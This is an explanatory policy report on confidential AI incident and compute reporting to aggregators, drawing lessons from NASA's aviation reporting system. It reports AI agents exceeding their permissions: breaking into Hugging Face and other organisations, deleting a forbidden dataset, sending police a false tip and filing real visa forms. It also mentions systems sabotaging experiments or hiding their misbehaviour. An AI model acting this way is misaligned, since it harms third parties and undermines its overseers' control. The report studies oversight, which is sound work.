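# Confidential Voluntary Reporting of AI Compute and Incident Data to Third-Party Aggregators

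## What confidential reporting to an aggregator is

In confidential reporting to an aggregator, competing firms send sensitive information to a third party, the aggregator, which knows who sent what but keeps the names secret and publishes only totals or general lessons. Companies that send information are called reporting firms, or members if the scheme has membership. The best-known model comes from US aviation, where staff have reported safety problems to the space agency NASA rather than to their regulator since 1975.

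AI companies would report information about incidents and compute. Incidents are events in which an AI system caused harm or broke the limits its operator set. Compute is the computing power a company uses to train and run its systems. Outsiders see little of either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) advised governments to develop systems for confidential reporting, possibly releasing only industry-wide aggregates, and listed both incidents and the use of compute among the data worth collecting.

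### The path of a report

In a hypothetical case, a developer leaves an AI agent running experiments overnight. The agent runs short of disk space and deletes a dataset that was off limits under its instructions. In the morning an engineer reads the logs, restores the data from a backup and tells the safety team. Nobody outside the company has lost anything.

Someone at the firm now has to decide whether the deleted dataset counts as an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Their working definition includes events that could have done harm as well as those that did, so the deletion qualifies. The OECD definition, quoted by Agarwal and Nene (2025) in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, requires actual harm to people, property or the environment,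 or an infringement of human rights, so a dataset restored from backup probably falls outside it. An aggregator has to choose a definition before the first report arrives, or two firms with identical mishaps could report different numbers.

An aggregator's reporting form could ask much the same questions as the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a developer that has signed the code must give public authorities a timeline of each serious incident, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective actions and an analysis of the root cause. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, followed by updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolution. An aggregator would want reports staggered in the same way, because a firm may know on the third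 day that files vanished but not know why.

When a report arrives, the aggregator's staff log it, check it against the definition, and call the engineer with questions. They then de-identify it by removing names and details that would reveal who reported it, such as the firm, the model, the exact date, and perhaps the size of the dataset. They have to remove enough to keep rivals from guessing the source while leaving enough for others to learn from. Finally, they compare the report with others. A single deleted dataset is weak evidence of a wider problem, but if four more firms have reported agents that deleted files to free up space, the aggregator can publish a notice describing the failure and the fix that worked.

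Compute figures take fewer steps to report than incidents, because there is no narrative to edit. At the end of the quarter, the firm's infrastructure team totals its chip-hours for each use, such as training, research experiments and serving customers. It might convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. The aggregator checks the units, asks the firm about any unusual jump, and adds its numbers to those of the other firms. It publishes only the sum, which conceals each firm's figures if enough firms contribute.

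### Seven design choices

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides and dams, and identified seven dimensions along which the systems differ.

| Dimension | Options | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning; accountability | Governments send nuclear incidents to the International Atomic Energy Agency so that others can learn; reports to the US nuclear regulator can end in enforcement |
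| Who reports, and to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Farm workers, doctors and poison control centres all contribute to US pesticide reporting |
| Type of incident | Safety; rights; security | A chatbot's advice injures someone; a model discriminates against job applicants; an intruder exploits a flaw in a model |
| Level of risk | Hazard; situation; near miss; harm event | A model can make political deepfakes; its developer releases it; a user makes one, but platforms remove it before it spreads; one spreads |
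| Enforcement | Voluntary; mandatory | Makers of medical devices must report malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration; near-miss systems are mostly voluntary |
| Anonymity | Open; confidential; anonymous | A company signs its report; only the aggregator knows the company; a web form records no sender |
| Action after the report | Sharing; public disclosure; audit; regulatory action | The US Coast Guard's response centre passes reports of railway accidents to the railway regulator |

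Proposals for AI have mostly skipped these choices. Of 30 academic and policy papers that Wei and Heim coded, three covered all seven dimensions, and 21 did not address whether anyone would know the reporter's identity.

The goal of a voluntary, confidential reporting scheme for AI firms is learning. Companies submit the reports, and the information is then shared and totals are published. The goal constrains the other design choices. Wei and Heim found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals favor opposing design choices. For example, a regulator that fines people over their voluntary reports will receive few of them.

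An aggregator that receives a confidential report knows the source and withholds it, whereas the source of an anonymous report is unknown even to the aggregator. The two are easy to confuse, partly because Wei and Heim's scheme lists "de-identified" as a synonym for "anonymous", although an aggregator also de-identifies confidential reports before publishing them. Anonymity protects the reporter better, but staff cannot ask follow-up questions or easily tell a true report from an invented one. Anonymous reporting hardly works for compute data, because an aggregator that does not know which firms have reported cannot tell whether a total is complete.

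Under voluntary reporting, a firm faces no formal penalty for not reporting, though it may receive some benefit if it does. Mandatory reporting imposes a legal penalty on firms that don't report. Mandates generally apply to severe harm, such as deaths and serious injuries, but most of the incidents that people could learn from are less severe. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. Another estimate is that near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the ratios are similar for AI, but if they are, a mandate limited to catastrophes would miss nearly all incidents and near misses.

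It also matters whether an employee or a company files the report. An employee worries about the employer's reaction, while a company worries about legal action and competitors. A company can attach logs and a root-cause analysis, probably after its lawyers have read them, whereas an employee can describe what they saw. Compute totals have to come from the company, because few employees know them and an employee who reported them without the company's approval would be leaking. Most company reporting in Wei and Heim's survey goes to a government agency. Reporting to a central industry body is rarer, so there are fewer precedents for an AI aggregator outside government than the popularity of incident reporting suggests.

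The terms are unsettled here too. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body, and information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body through which leading developers exchange safety information, counts a developer's voluntary briefing of a regulator as sharing. A confidential report to a private aggregator fits neither term well, because it is voluntary, like sharing, but goes one way and on a fixed form, like reporting.

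### Why incidents and compute need different handling

Two of Wei and Heim's dimensions, the type of incident and the level of risk, don't apply to compute figures, because those figures don't describe events.

Serious incidents are rare and irregular, and reports of them are useful for their accounts of what happened. A count alone is hard to interpret. If reports rise from seven in one quarter to twelve in the next, the systems may have failed more often, more people may have used them, or the firms may have become better at noticing incidents or more willing to report them. To handle these reports, the aggregator needs people who can read logs and work out causes. Compute figures arrive every quarter whether or not anything has gone wrong, and the aggregator needs statisticians to combine them into a total, which is the useful result.

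Chan and colleagues propose both an incident metric and a compute metric for tracking how far AI is automating AI research. The first is the number and severity of "subversion incidents", in which a system tries, for example, to sabotage experiments or hide its own misbehaviour. The second is how a company distributes its compute across research activities. They rate compute as relatively straightforward for a company to track and incidents as somewhat harder, since someone must first define a subversion incident and build a way to detect one. Tracking compute also requires classifying what each block of chip time was for.

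Firms also have different reasons for keeping the two kinds of data secret. An incident report embarrasses the firm and may be used as evidence against it, possibly for years. A rival could use a compute figure to estimate the size of a current training run and perhaps when to expect the next model, though the figure probably becomes outdated fairly quickly as firms buy more chips. So a firm might trust an aggregator with one kind of data but not the other, and a promise to keep data out of lawsuits does little for a firm worried about competitors.

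### What public sources miss

Without a confidential channel, outsiders depend on what reaches the public, which for incidents mostly means press coverage. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged the three main public databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. About two-thirds came from the OECD's monitor, which groups news stories automatically. The rest came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, which accept submissions from anyone but receive them from few people. When Agarwal and Nene examined the AI Incident Database in May 2024, four named individuals had submitted about half of its 657 incidents, and the Guardian was the most common source. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) report that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered in the media is submitted,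 almost all of it from English-language reports. One prolific submitter told them that they stopped working on an incident when new articles added nothing or they ran out of time.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the route into a public database as a funnel. Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure, and the record has to reach someone who reports it. The biases at each stage multiply. If a funnel had four stages and half of the events reaching each stage passed it, one in sixteen would get through. A US chatbot that says something shocking and goes viral gets in easily. The paper contrasts this with a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English. The model penalises certain postcodes until its owner replaces it, without anyone having identified the pattern.

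Slow harms are poorly recorded for a related reason: they do not happen on a particular day. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, expects the databases to under-count emotional dependency and subtle persuasion. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) makes the same point about cumulative harms and about concealed use, such as using AI at work where it is forbidden. It suggests that a confidential repository then in development at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, might make the record more representative.

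The most important gap for an aggregator is events that never become known outside the firm. The AIAAIC Repository counts an event as an incident only if it "becomes public", which excludes the deleted dataset. OpenAI's models were still in internal testing when they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the episode differed from earlier misbehaviour because it did real harm to an uninvolved third party. If a similar failure had no outside victim, journalists would have had nothing to find.

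Companies seldom volunteer the information elsewhere. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the filings that listed companies make to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported 33 of them (1.7%) in those filings. The low rate does not necessarily mean that companies concealed incidents, because securities law requires them to disclose only what matters to investors, and one bad chatbot answer does not matter to a shareholder in Alphabet. The figure also covers only incidents that the databases had picked up, so it cannot show how many others companies kept internal.

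Firms hold much of the missing information. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a government agency. If users of AI behave similarly, companies already have the complaints. Confidential reporting could bring these to an aggregator, along with near misses and internal failures. It would not help in the credit-scoring case, where the firm itself may never have noticed the problem.

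Outside analysts can estimate compute from company accounts, chip sales and data-centre construction, but they cannot tell from a capital budget in dollars how a firm divided its chips between training and serving customers. Some of the most important developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, were also missing from the securities filings that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, because they were still private companies.

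### The parts of a scheme

A voluntary scheme must first give firms a reason to report, since they lose nothing by staying silent and a report may end up in a lawsuit. The aggregator needs a firewall, meaning legal, organisational and technical barriers that keep raw reports away from regulators, rivals, litigants and any other business the aggregator runs. The law also has to protect the reports, because the aggregator's promise of secrecy will not stop a court order. When it publishes, the aggregator must apply disclosure control, the statistical rules that prevent a reader from working out one contributor's figure from a total. Someone has to check that the reports are true and complete, which is difficult when outsiders cannot see them. Members will also want something in return for their data, though competition law limits what rivals may learn about one another.

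## Why firms under-report, and what it does to the data

A firm that finds an incident in its own logs can usually keep quiet about it, and often has sound financial reasons to. Firms may also fail to notice an incident. In both cases the aggregator never receives a report, and unreported incidents tend to differ from reported ones.

### What a firm risks and what it gains

Lawsuits are the most obvious risk. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those details would help prevent the next incident, but they would also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what the company knew and when. A non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology has already sued OpenAI after the company's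 agents broke into Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. It followed a public event, but a leaked report would probably give a future plaintiff better evidence.

Regulators and politicians also ask questions once they know about an incident. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. In a follow-up letter, US Rep. Casar's office asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or its testing contractor, Irregular, had seen odd activity before the company began its review. In October Anthropic told the White House about further incidents. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* quotes the official response, which described "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and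 other systems".

Rivals could learn a good deal from a leaked report, especially one about an AI agent. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report on a compromised agent should contain. A full description can include the agent's memory, permissions, tools, code and messages, much of which a developer would normally guard as a trade secret. A leak might also lead customers to switch suppliers and investors to value the company less. For Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, bad news around the listing would be especially costly.

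A report may also contain other organisations' secrets. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations its models had reached, partly at the organisations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gave less detail about each case for the same reason.

The gains from reporting are smaller and harder to estimate. A firm may get help with a diagnosis, some goodwill from officials, and credit for honesty if the story comes out later. Even the goodwill can come with reservations. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, who found Anthropic's voluntary disclosure encouraging but said it underscored the need for independent verification.

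### A decision rule

A simple inequality puts these considerations on one scale. A firm that cares only about money should report an incident if

B + qS > λD + h

B is the firm's benefit from reporting. The event surfaces anyway with probability q, and S is the extra penalty the firm then pays for having concealed it. The report leaks with probability λ, and D is the damage from a leak. The handling cost, h, is mostly engineers' and lawyers' time. The left side adds up what the firm gains by reporting, including the penalty it avoids, and the right side what reporting costs. Neither side includes the ordinary damage from the event becoming public on its own, because the firm suffers it whether or not it reported.

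To illustrate with invented figures, let B be $0.1m, q 10%, S $2m, λ 5%, D $10m and h $0.02m. The left side is 0.1 + 0.1 × 2 = $0.30m. The right side is larger, at 0.05 × 10 + 0.02 = $0.52m, so the firm does not report.

A good firewall might cut the chance of a leak to 1%. The right side then falls to $0.12m and the firm reports. An audit might instead raise the chance that the event surfaces anyway to 25%, which lifts the left side to $0.60m, and the firm also reports. The firm breaks even at a 2.8% chance of a leak or a 21% chance of discovery. For the firm to report, a legal shield would have to lower D below $5.6m, or better services for members would have to more than triple B.

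The rule counts D in full even when the story is already public, though a leak presumably does less harm then. Counting D only in the 90% of cases where the event would have stayed hidden lowers the right side to $0.47m, which doesn't change the result here. A larger problem is that the firm acts on its own guess about λ, and a new aggregator has no track record to reassure it. The experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues worried about data leaking from incident reports and about attacks on the reporting infrastructure. Their worry seems reasonable, since detailed accounts of how AI agents fail would be worth stealing.

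The rule also gives some idea of which events firms don't report. The table applies it to three invented events, with B, λ and h unchanged.

| Invented event | q | S | D | B + qS | λD + h | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes some scratch files | 1% | $0.5m | $1m | $0.105m | $0.07m | Report |
| A serious failure stays inside the firm | 10% | $2m | $10m | $0.30m | $0.52m | Stay silent |
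| An agent breaks into another company | 60% | $5m | $20m | $3.10m | $1.02m | Report |

With these numbers, the aggregator receives reports of trivial mishaps, which do a firm little harm to admit, and of break-ins that outsiders would probably have discovered anyway. It misses serious internal failures, which only a confidential channel could bring out. Other numbers would change the pattern, but firms would still not report the event in the middle row whenever a leak would be very damaging and the event is unlikely to become known unless they report it.

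A high penalty for concealment (S) gives a company a reason not to look for incidents, because it cannot conceal what it does not know about. Investigators ask who knew what and when, as Casar did in his letter, and a company that keeps few logs can tell them less. A scheme that punishes concealment therefore needs to reward firms for searching, or at least check that they search.

### When silence looks like bad news

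Economists have a more hopeful argument, that firms disclose even poor results because silence looks worse. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) develop it for sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it. Suppose five AI firms had 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 incidents last year. If all of them stay silent, customers assume each had the average, 10, so the firms with 0 and 5 do better by publishing. Customers then work out that the silent firms average 15, so the firm with 10 publishes. The remaining two average 17.5, so the firm with 15 publishes too, and everyone can tell that the last silent firm had the most incidents.

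For this to work, disclosure must cost little, customers must be able to check the numbers, and they must know that every firm has a number to disclose. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) drops the last assumption. In its model, investors cannot tell whether a company's managers have any news. Managers can prove any news they have but cannot prove that they have none, so those with bad news can keep quiet and pass for managers with no news.

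A small example shows how much they can hide. Say a firm is worth anything from 0 to 100, all values equally likely, and the chance that its managers have learned the value is p. Investors price a silent firm at the average of all the firms that would be silent. Managers who know the value disclose it if it is above that price and hide it if it is below. The cut-off x, where they are indifferent, solves

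x = [(1 − p) × 50 + p × (x/100) × (x/2)] / [(1 − p) + p × (x/100)]

The first term in the numerator stands for firms whose managers know nothing, worth 50 on average, and the second for firms whose managers know and hide, worth x/2 on average. The denominator is the total share of silent firms. If p is 50%, x is about 41, and managers hide any value below that. If p is 90%, they hide only values below about 24. At 100% the cut-off is zero and managers hide nothing, as in Grossman and Milgrom.

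Outsiders can infer little from a lack of AI incident reports unless they know roughly how likely the firm's monitoring was to catch a failure. If an auditor confirmed that a developer reviews its agents' logs every week, a quarter without reports would be stronger evidence that no failures occurred, even if the auditor had not examined any incidents.

Earlier voluntary promises show how hard it is to interpret a company's silence. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53% overall but 17% on protecting model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero on that promise, which meant that the researchers had found no adequate public evidence. Some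 of them may have had poor security, and others good security that they preferred not to describe. The public could not tell which, because nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises.

Confidentiality further weakens the pressure to report, because customers and investors cannot penalize a firm for not reporting if they cannot see who reported. The aggregator could still publish a list of members that filed on time, including those that filed to say they had nothing to report, without revealing the contents of any report.

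Compute data fit the hopeful argument better in one respect. Everyone knows that a large developer has a figure to report, so an aggregator would notice if its return were missing. But the other two conditions fail, because rivals could profit from the figure and outsiders cannot easily check it. Firms that under-report compute would therefore be more likely to submit a figure that is too low, or to classify a training run as some other use, than to submit nothing.

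### Who benefits from a report

Much of the value of an incident report goes to firms other than the one that wrote it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models companies that can share what they know about protecting their computers. On its own, a company spends on security until the next dollar would prevent only a dollar of losses. When companies share information, each can reach the same level of protection for less money, so all can benefit. But each is also tempted to use what the others share and contribute nothing. In the model, companies without some incentive to share free-ride and invest too little in security.

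With the invented figures above, reporting would cost the firm a net $0.22m. If nine other members would each gain $0.05m from reading about the failure, the report would be worth $0.45m to them, and the ten firms together would be $0.23m better off. The firm still stays silent because none of the $0.45m reaches it. B includes only what a firm gets *because* it reported. If the aggregator sends its warnings to all members whether or not they report, those warnings add nothing to B, however useful they are.

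Something similar happened in July 2026, although in public. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted Anthropic to review its own test records (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and Anthropic found the three break-ins it announced a week later. Anthropic could then fix its tests and warn the organisations affected. None of that helped OpenAI, which was competing with Anthropic and facing a lawsuit.

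### What hospital records reveal

Nobody has measured what share of AI incidents goes unreported. Hospitals offer better evidence, because a patient's chart usually shows signs of harm whether or not anyone files a report.

*"Global Trigger Tool" Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater Than Previously Measured* (Classen et al., 2011) compared three ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large US hospitals that already had patient-safety programmes. The first was voluntary reports from staff, and the second was a set of government safety indicators, which pick out likely harm from the codes in administrative data. The third was chart review, in which trained reviewers looked for triggers, such as a drug given to reverse an overdose, and checked whether each patient had come to harm. Together the three methods found 393 adverse events. Chart review found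 354 of them, the indicators 35 and the voluntary reports 4, or about 1%.

*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Inspector General of the US health department, 2012) estimated that hospitals' own reporting systems contained 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Physicians reviewed the records of a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008, and investigators asked the hospitals which of the harmful events in those records had been entered in their systems. According to hospital administrators, staff had not regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not this time (the figures are rounded). Of the 40 events that staff did report, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy.

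The two estimates differ by a factor of about fourteen, so neither gives a rate that one could apply to AI. The reasons for not reporting are more useful. Hospital staff were reporting to their own hospital, not to a competitor or a regulator, and they did not think they were supposed to report most of the missing events. The decision rule does little to explain those omissions, because nobody weighed a leak against a penalty. The engineer in the earlier example, who restores a deleted dataset from backup, could easily think no more about it. A firewall would not help in that case, but a clear definition of what to report and an automatic search of the logs might.

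### How late the AI reports of 2026 came

An AI developer can search its agents' logs for incidents much as a hospital can search patients' charts, and Anthropic did so in July. It says that it began reading transcripts on 23 July and had identified all three break-ins by the next day. The earliest dated from April, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), so the evidence had been in the records for up to about three months. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, and the two that it managed to reach had not detected anything.

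The false police tip took longer. Anthropic had set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. On 18 July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police department's form to submit an invented sighting. The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. According to the police statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, Anthropic discovered the incident on 28 September and notified the department on 7 October. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic's own report dates the notification to 8 October, after its technical review was complete.

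| Incident | When it happened | Developer found out | Affected party found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, for the two it reached | 30 July |
| Anthropic's model sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 or 8 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | 16 July |

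The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Seventy-two days passed before Anthropic knew, and another nine or ten before the police did. Better monitoring could have shortened the 72 days, but a stronger incentive to report could have shortened only the nine or ten that followed.

In the Hugging Face case, the victim found out first. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI concluded four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's August technical report. A confidential scheme among developers would have had no report of the attack to share during those four days, because OpenAI did not yet know it was responsible. Reports from victims could help in some such cases, but not in cases like Anthropic's break-ins, where the victims had noticed nothing either.

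Two more delays are harder to split into time to detect and time to disclose. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, says that 84 days passed between the breach of Australia's Medicare portal and OpenAI's notice to Australia. It also says that Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. These are a commentator's figures rather than the companies' own, and each covers the whole period from breach to notice or confirmation, so they do not show how long OpenAI or Google knew before telling anyone. According to press coverage that Bot Mutiny summarises, Google disclosed the breaches only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, which looks more like late disclosure than late detection. Google says that the model stopped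 each time.

Victims can lose evidence during either kind of delay. The Mitiga executive notes that companies typically keep their system logs for 90 days. A victim that hears after 84 days has less than a week to save its own record of the break-in, and one that hears after four months may have no record left to compare with the developer's account.

### When the reporting rate changes

A low reporting rate would be tolerable if it stayed constant, because the aggregator would undercount events but still get the trend right. When the rate changes, the trend in reports can mislead. Suppose that 100 events occur in one year and firms report 20% of them, which gives 20 reports. The next year, firms fix some of their problems and trust the aggregator more, so only 80 events occur and firms report 40% of them. The aggregator now receives 32 reports, 60% more than the year before, even though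 events fell by 20%.

A fall in the reporting rate can also hide a rise in events. If a leak frightened the members and the rate dropped to 10%, 150 events would produce 15 reports, and the industry would seem to be getting safer. To tell whether events are rising or falling, the aggregator needs an independent estimate of the reporting rate, which means checking a sample of firms' records.

The AI disclosures of 2026 came in such a period of change. Anthropic's review started with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. The company later extended it to tests on live websites, internal use and some of its training environments, according to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese news report. Each extension turned up more incidents, some months old. TechRadar counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions disclosed by four developers between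 July and October. Agents may well have misbehaved more often in those months, but developers were also searching harder, and the total does not show how much each contributed to the increase.

The same article puts the true number at more than 80, based on its author's own count. Some of the difference could come from how one counts incidents. In one case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model could not load a practice copy of a US visa form, so it found the real one and filed 20 incomplete applications across May and August, which could count as one incident or 20.

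An aggregator can deal with part of this by recording when each event happened, when the firm discovered it and when the firm reported it. A chart by date of report would put the police tip and the visa applications in October, while a chart by date of event would put the tip in July and the applications in May and August. However, the latest months on a chart by date of event always look too safe until the late reports come in.

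Under-reporting also distorts comparisons between firms. A developer that reads all its transcripts will report more incidents than one that reads none, even if its systems behave better. Ranking firms by number of reports would therefore penalize those that looked hardest for incidents.

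## Keeping reports away from the regulator, as aviation does

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514, approaching Dulles airport outside Washington in a storm, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and flew into a Virginia ridge, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators then learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the high ground. According to NASA's *ASRS*, a paper on the reporting system that grew out of the crash, the United pilots told their company's new internal reporting programme, and United warned its other pilots, but no channel existed for warning TWA's.

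The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), may have known too. Linda Connell, who directed the reporting system until 2018, said in an interview for *Safety through confidentiality*, from the pilots' association AOPA, that United had told the FAA about the confusing clearance and that the FAA did not know what to do with the information. But NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists the United incident as "shared within company only".

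The FAA opened its own reporting programme in spring 1975. It promised to waive some penalties for people who reported incidents promptly, except in cases of crime, accident, recklessness, wilful misconduct or gross negligence. Reynard, in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, recalls that people in aviation were uneasy about sending sensitive reports to the agency that could punish them. By Connell's account, the programme received no reports in its first six months, and the main pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the one to receive them.

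In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement with NASA, which did aviation research and had no power to discipline anyone. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976, run by NASA and funded by the FAA. It received 1,464 reports in its first quarter, according to Billings, one of its founders at NASA.

The FAA offered to waive penalties under both programmes, so the jump from none to 1,464 suggests the recipient mattered a great deal. But the comparison is imperfect. The zero comes from Connell's memory, and she also credits the FAA's deputy administrator with insisting on strong immunity, so the terms may have improved at about the same time. Some pilots may also have held off reporting in the autumn of 1975 because they knew NASA was about to take over.

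### What happens to a report

Gabriel Accascina, a commercial pilot and former United Nations official, describes a typical incident in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. He was flying near the controlled airspace around a major California airport when another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The controller had told him to stay out, but he thought he had permission to enter and flew through a corner of the zone.

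A pilot in that position fills in a form, usually online. The identity strip at the top has the pilot's name and contact details, and the rest describes what happened. Two analysts read the report within five working days. Most of the system's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. They first look for reports that the system does not protect, as defined in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the current rules. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes. Both kinds of report keep the names on them. The analysts also flag urgent hazards and group reports of the same event, since the controller may have filed one as well.

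An analyst can call the pilot to fill in gaps, such as the exact words heard on the radio, but may not call the controller for the other side. Reynard explains that the system's mandate forbids staff from checking a report with anyone except the reporter, and that they also lack the resources to investigate.

When the analysis is finished, NASA stamps the strip with a date, returns it to the pilot and keeps no copy. The pilot has proof of having reported in time, and the confidential report is now anonymous because nobody at NASA can look up who wrote it. Analysts also delete the names of other people and of companies, and may replace the airport's name with "ZZZ". Until 1995, according to the FAA, they removed the make and model of the aircraft too, which must have made the records much less useful to anyone looking for a faulty part.

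The analysts then code the report by cause and type of event, a colleague checks the coding, and the record goes into a public database. NASA destroys the original. Connell put the share of reports processed this way at about 7% in 2018, and an FAA page puts it at less than 20%. For the others, NASA keeps only a broad category.

An urgent report can produce an alert long before that. NASA sends the de-identified facts to whoever can fix the problem, such as an airport, a manufacturer or the FAA, but cannot order them to act. After a 2023 notice about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway. When a solar power plant in the California desert dazzled pilots, reports to the ASRS led to an alert, and the plant eventually repositioned its mirrors.

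### What the FAA promises in return

Reynard distinguishes two promises the FAA makes to reporters. Use immunity means the FAA will not use the report against them. Transactional immunity means it will waive the penalty for the event itself, even if it has evidence from other sources.

Use immunity comes from a federal regulation, section 91.25 of title 14, which bars the FAA from using ASRS reports, or information derived from them, in any enforcement action, except for information about crimes and accidents. The FAA has also agreed not to ask NASA who filed a report.

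The waiver of penalties appears only in the FAA's circular, which does not have the force of law. The FAA may still record that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years;
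- the person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

Accascina qualified because he entered the airspace by mistake. A pilot who deliberately took the same route to save fuel would not have qualified. The waiver applies even if the FAA already knows about the violation, as AOPA tells its members, so a pilot who hears from a controller about a possible violation has good reason to file that evening.

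The original waiver was broader, but the FAA narrowed it in July 1979 after a controversy over whether reporters needed it at all. Reynard thinks that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system. He considers use immunity essential but can imagine a successful system without the waiver. According to AOPA, about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, which lends that possibility some support.

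### Two million reports and no rate

By April 2026 the ASRS had received over 2.3 million reports and was generally taking in more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). In its early days it averaged about 400 a month. This growth is poor evidence that flying has become more dangerous, or even that pilots have become more candid, because an airline can raise the total by starting to forward its files, even if incidents do not increase. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing on the burden of its forms, NASA expected about 126,000 ASRS reports a year, with airlines forwarding 107,100 (85%) of them from their own programmes. The total can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. It dropped from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

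NASA does not claim to measure how often things go wrong. Its paper on the system warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events, "although they are sometimes treated as such". The FAA gives some of the reasons: people may not have heard of the system, some groups are keener to report than others, and an event may not seem serious enough to report. The FAA advises against using the data for distributions or trends. Most of the details also go unchecked. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that the agency does not verify reports, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figure.

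NASA tried to fill the gap by surveying pilots about the safety events they had experienced and how much they had flown. The National Academies found many of the answers implausible. Some airline pilots appeared to have flown 300 to 650 flights in 60 days, or about 5 to 11 a day. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported the conclusion that the survey should not be used to measure rates or trends either.

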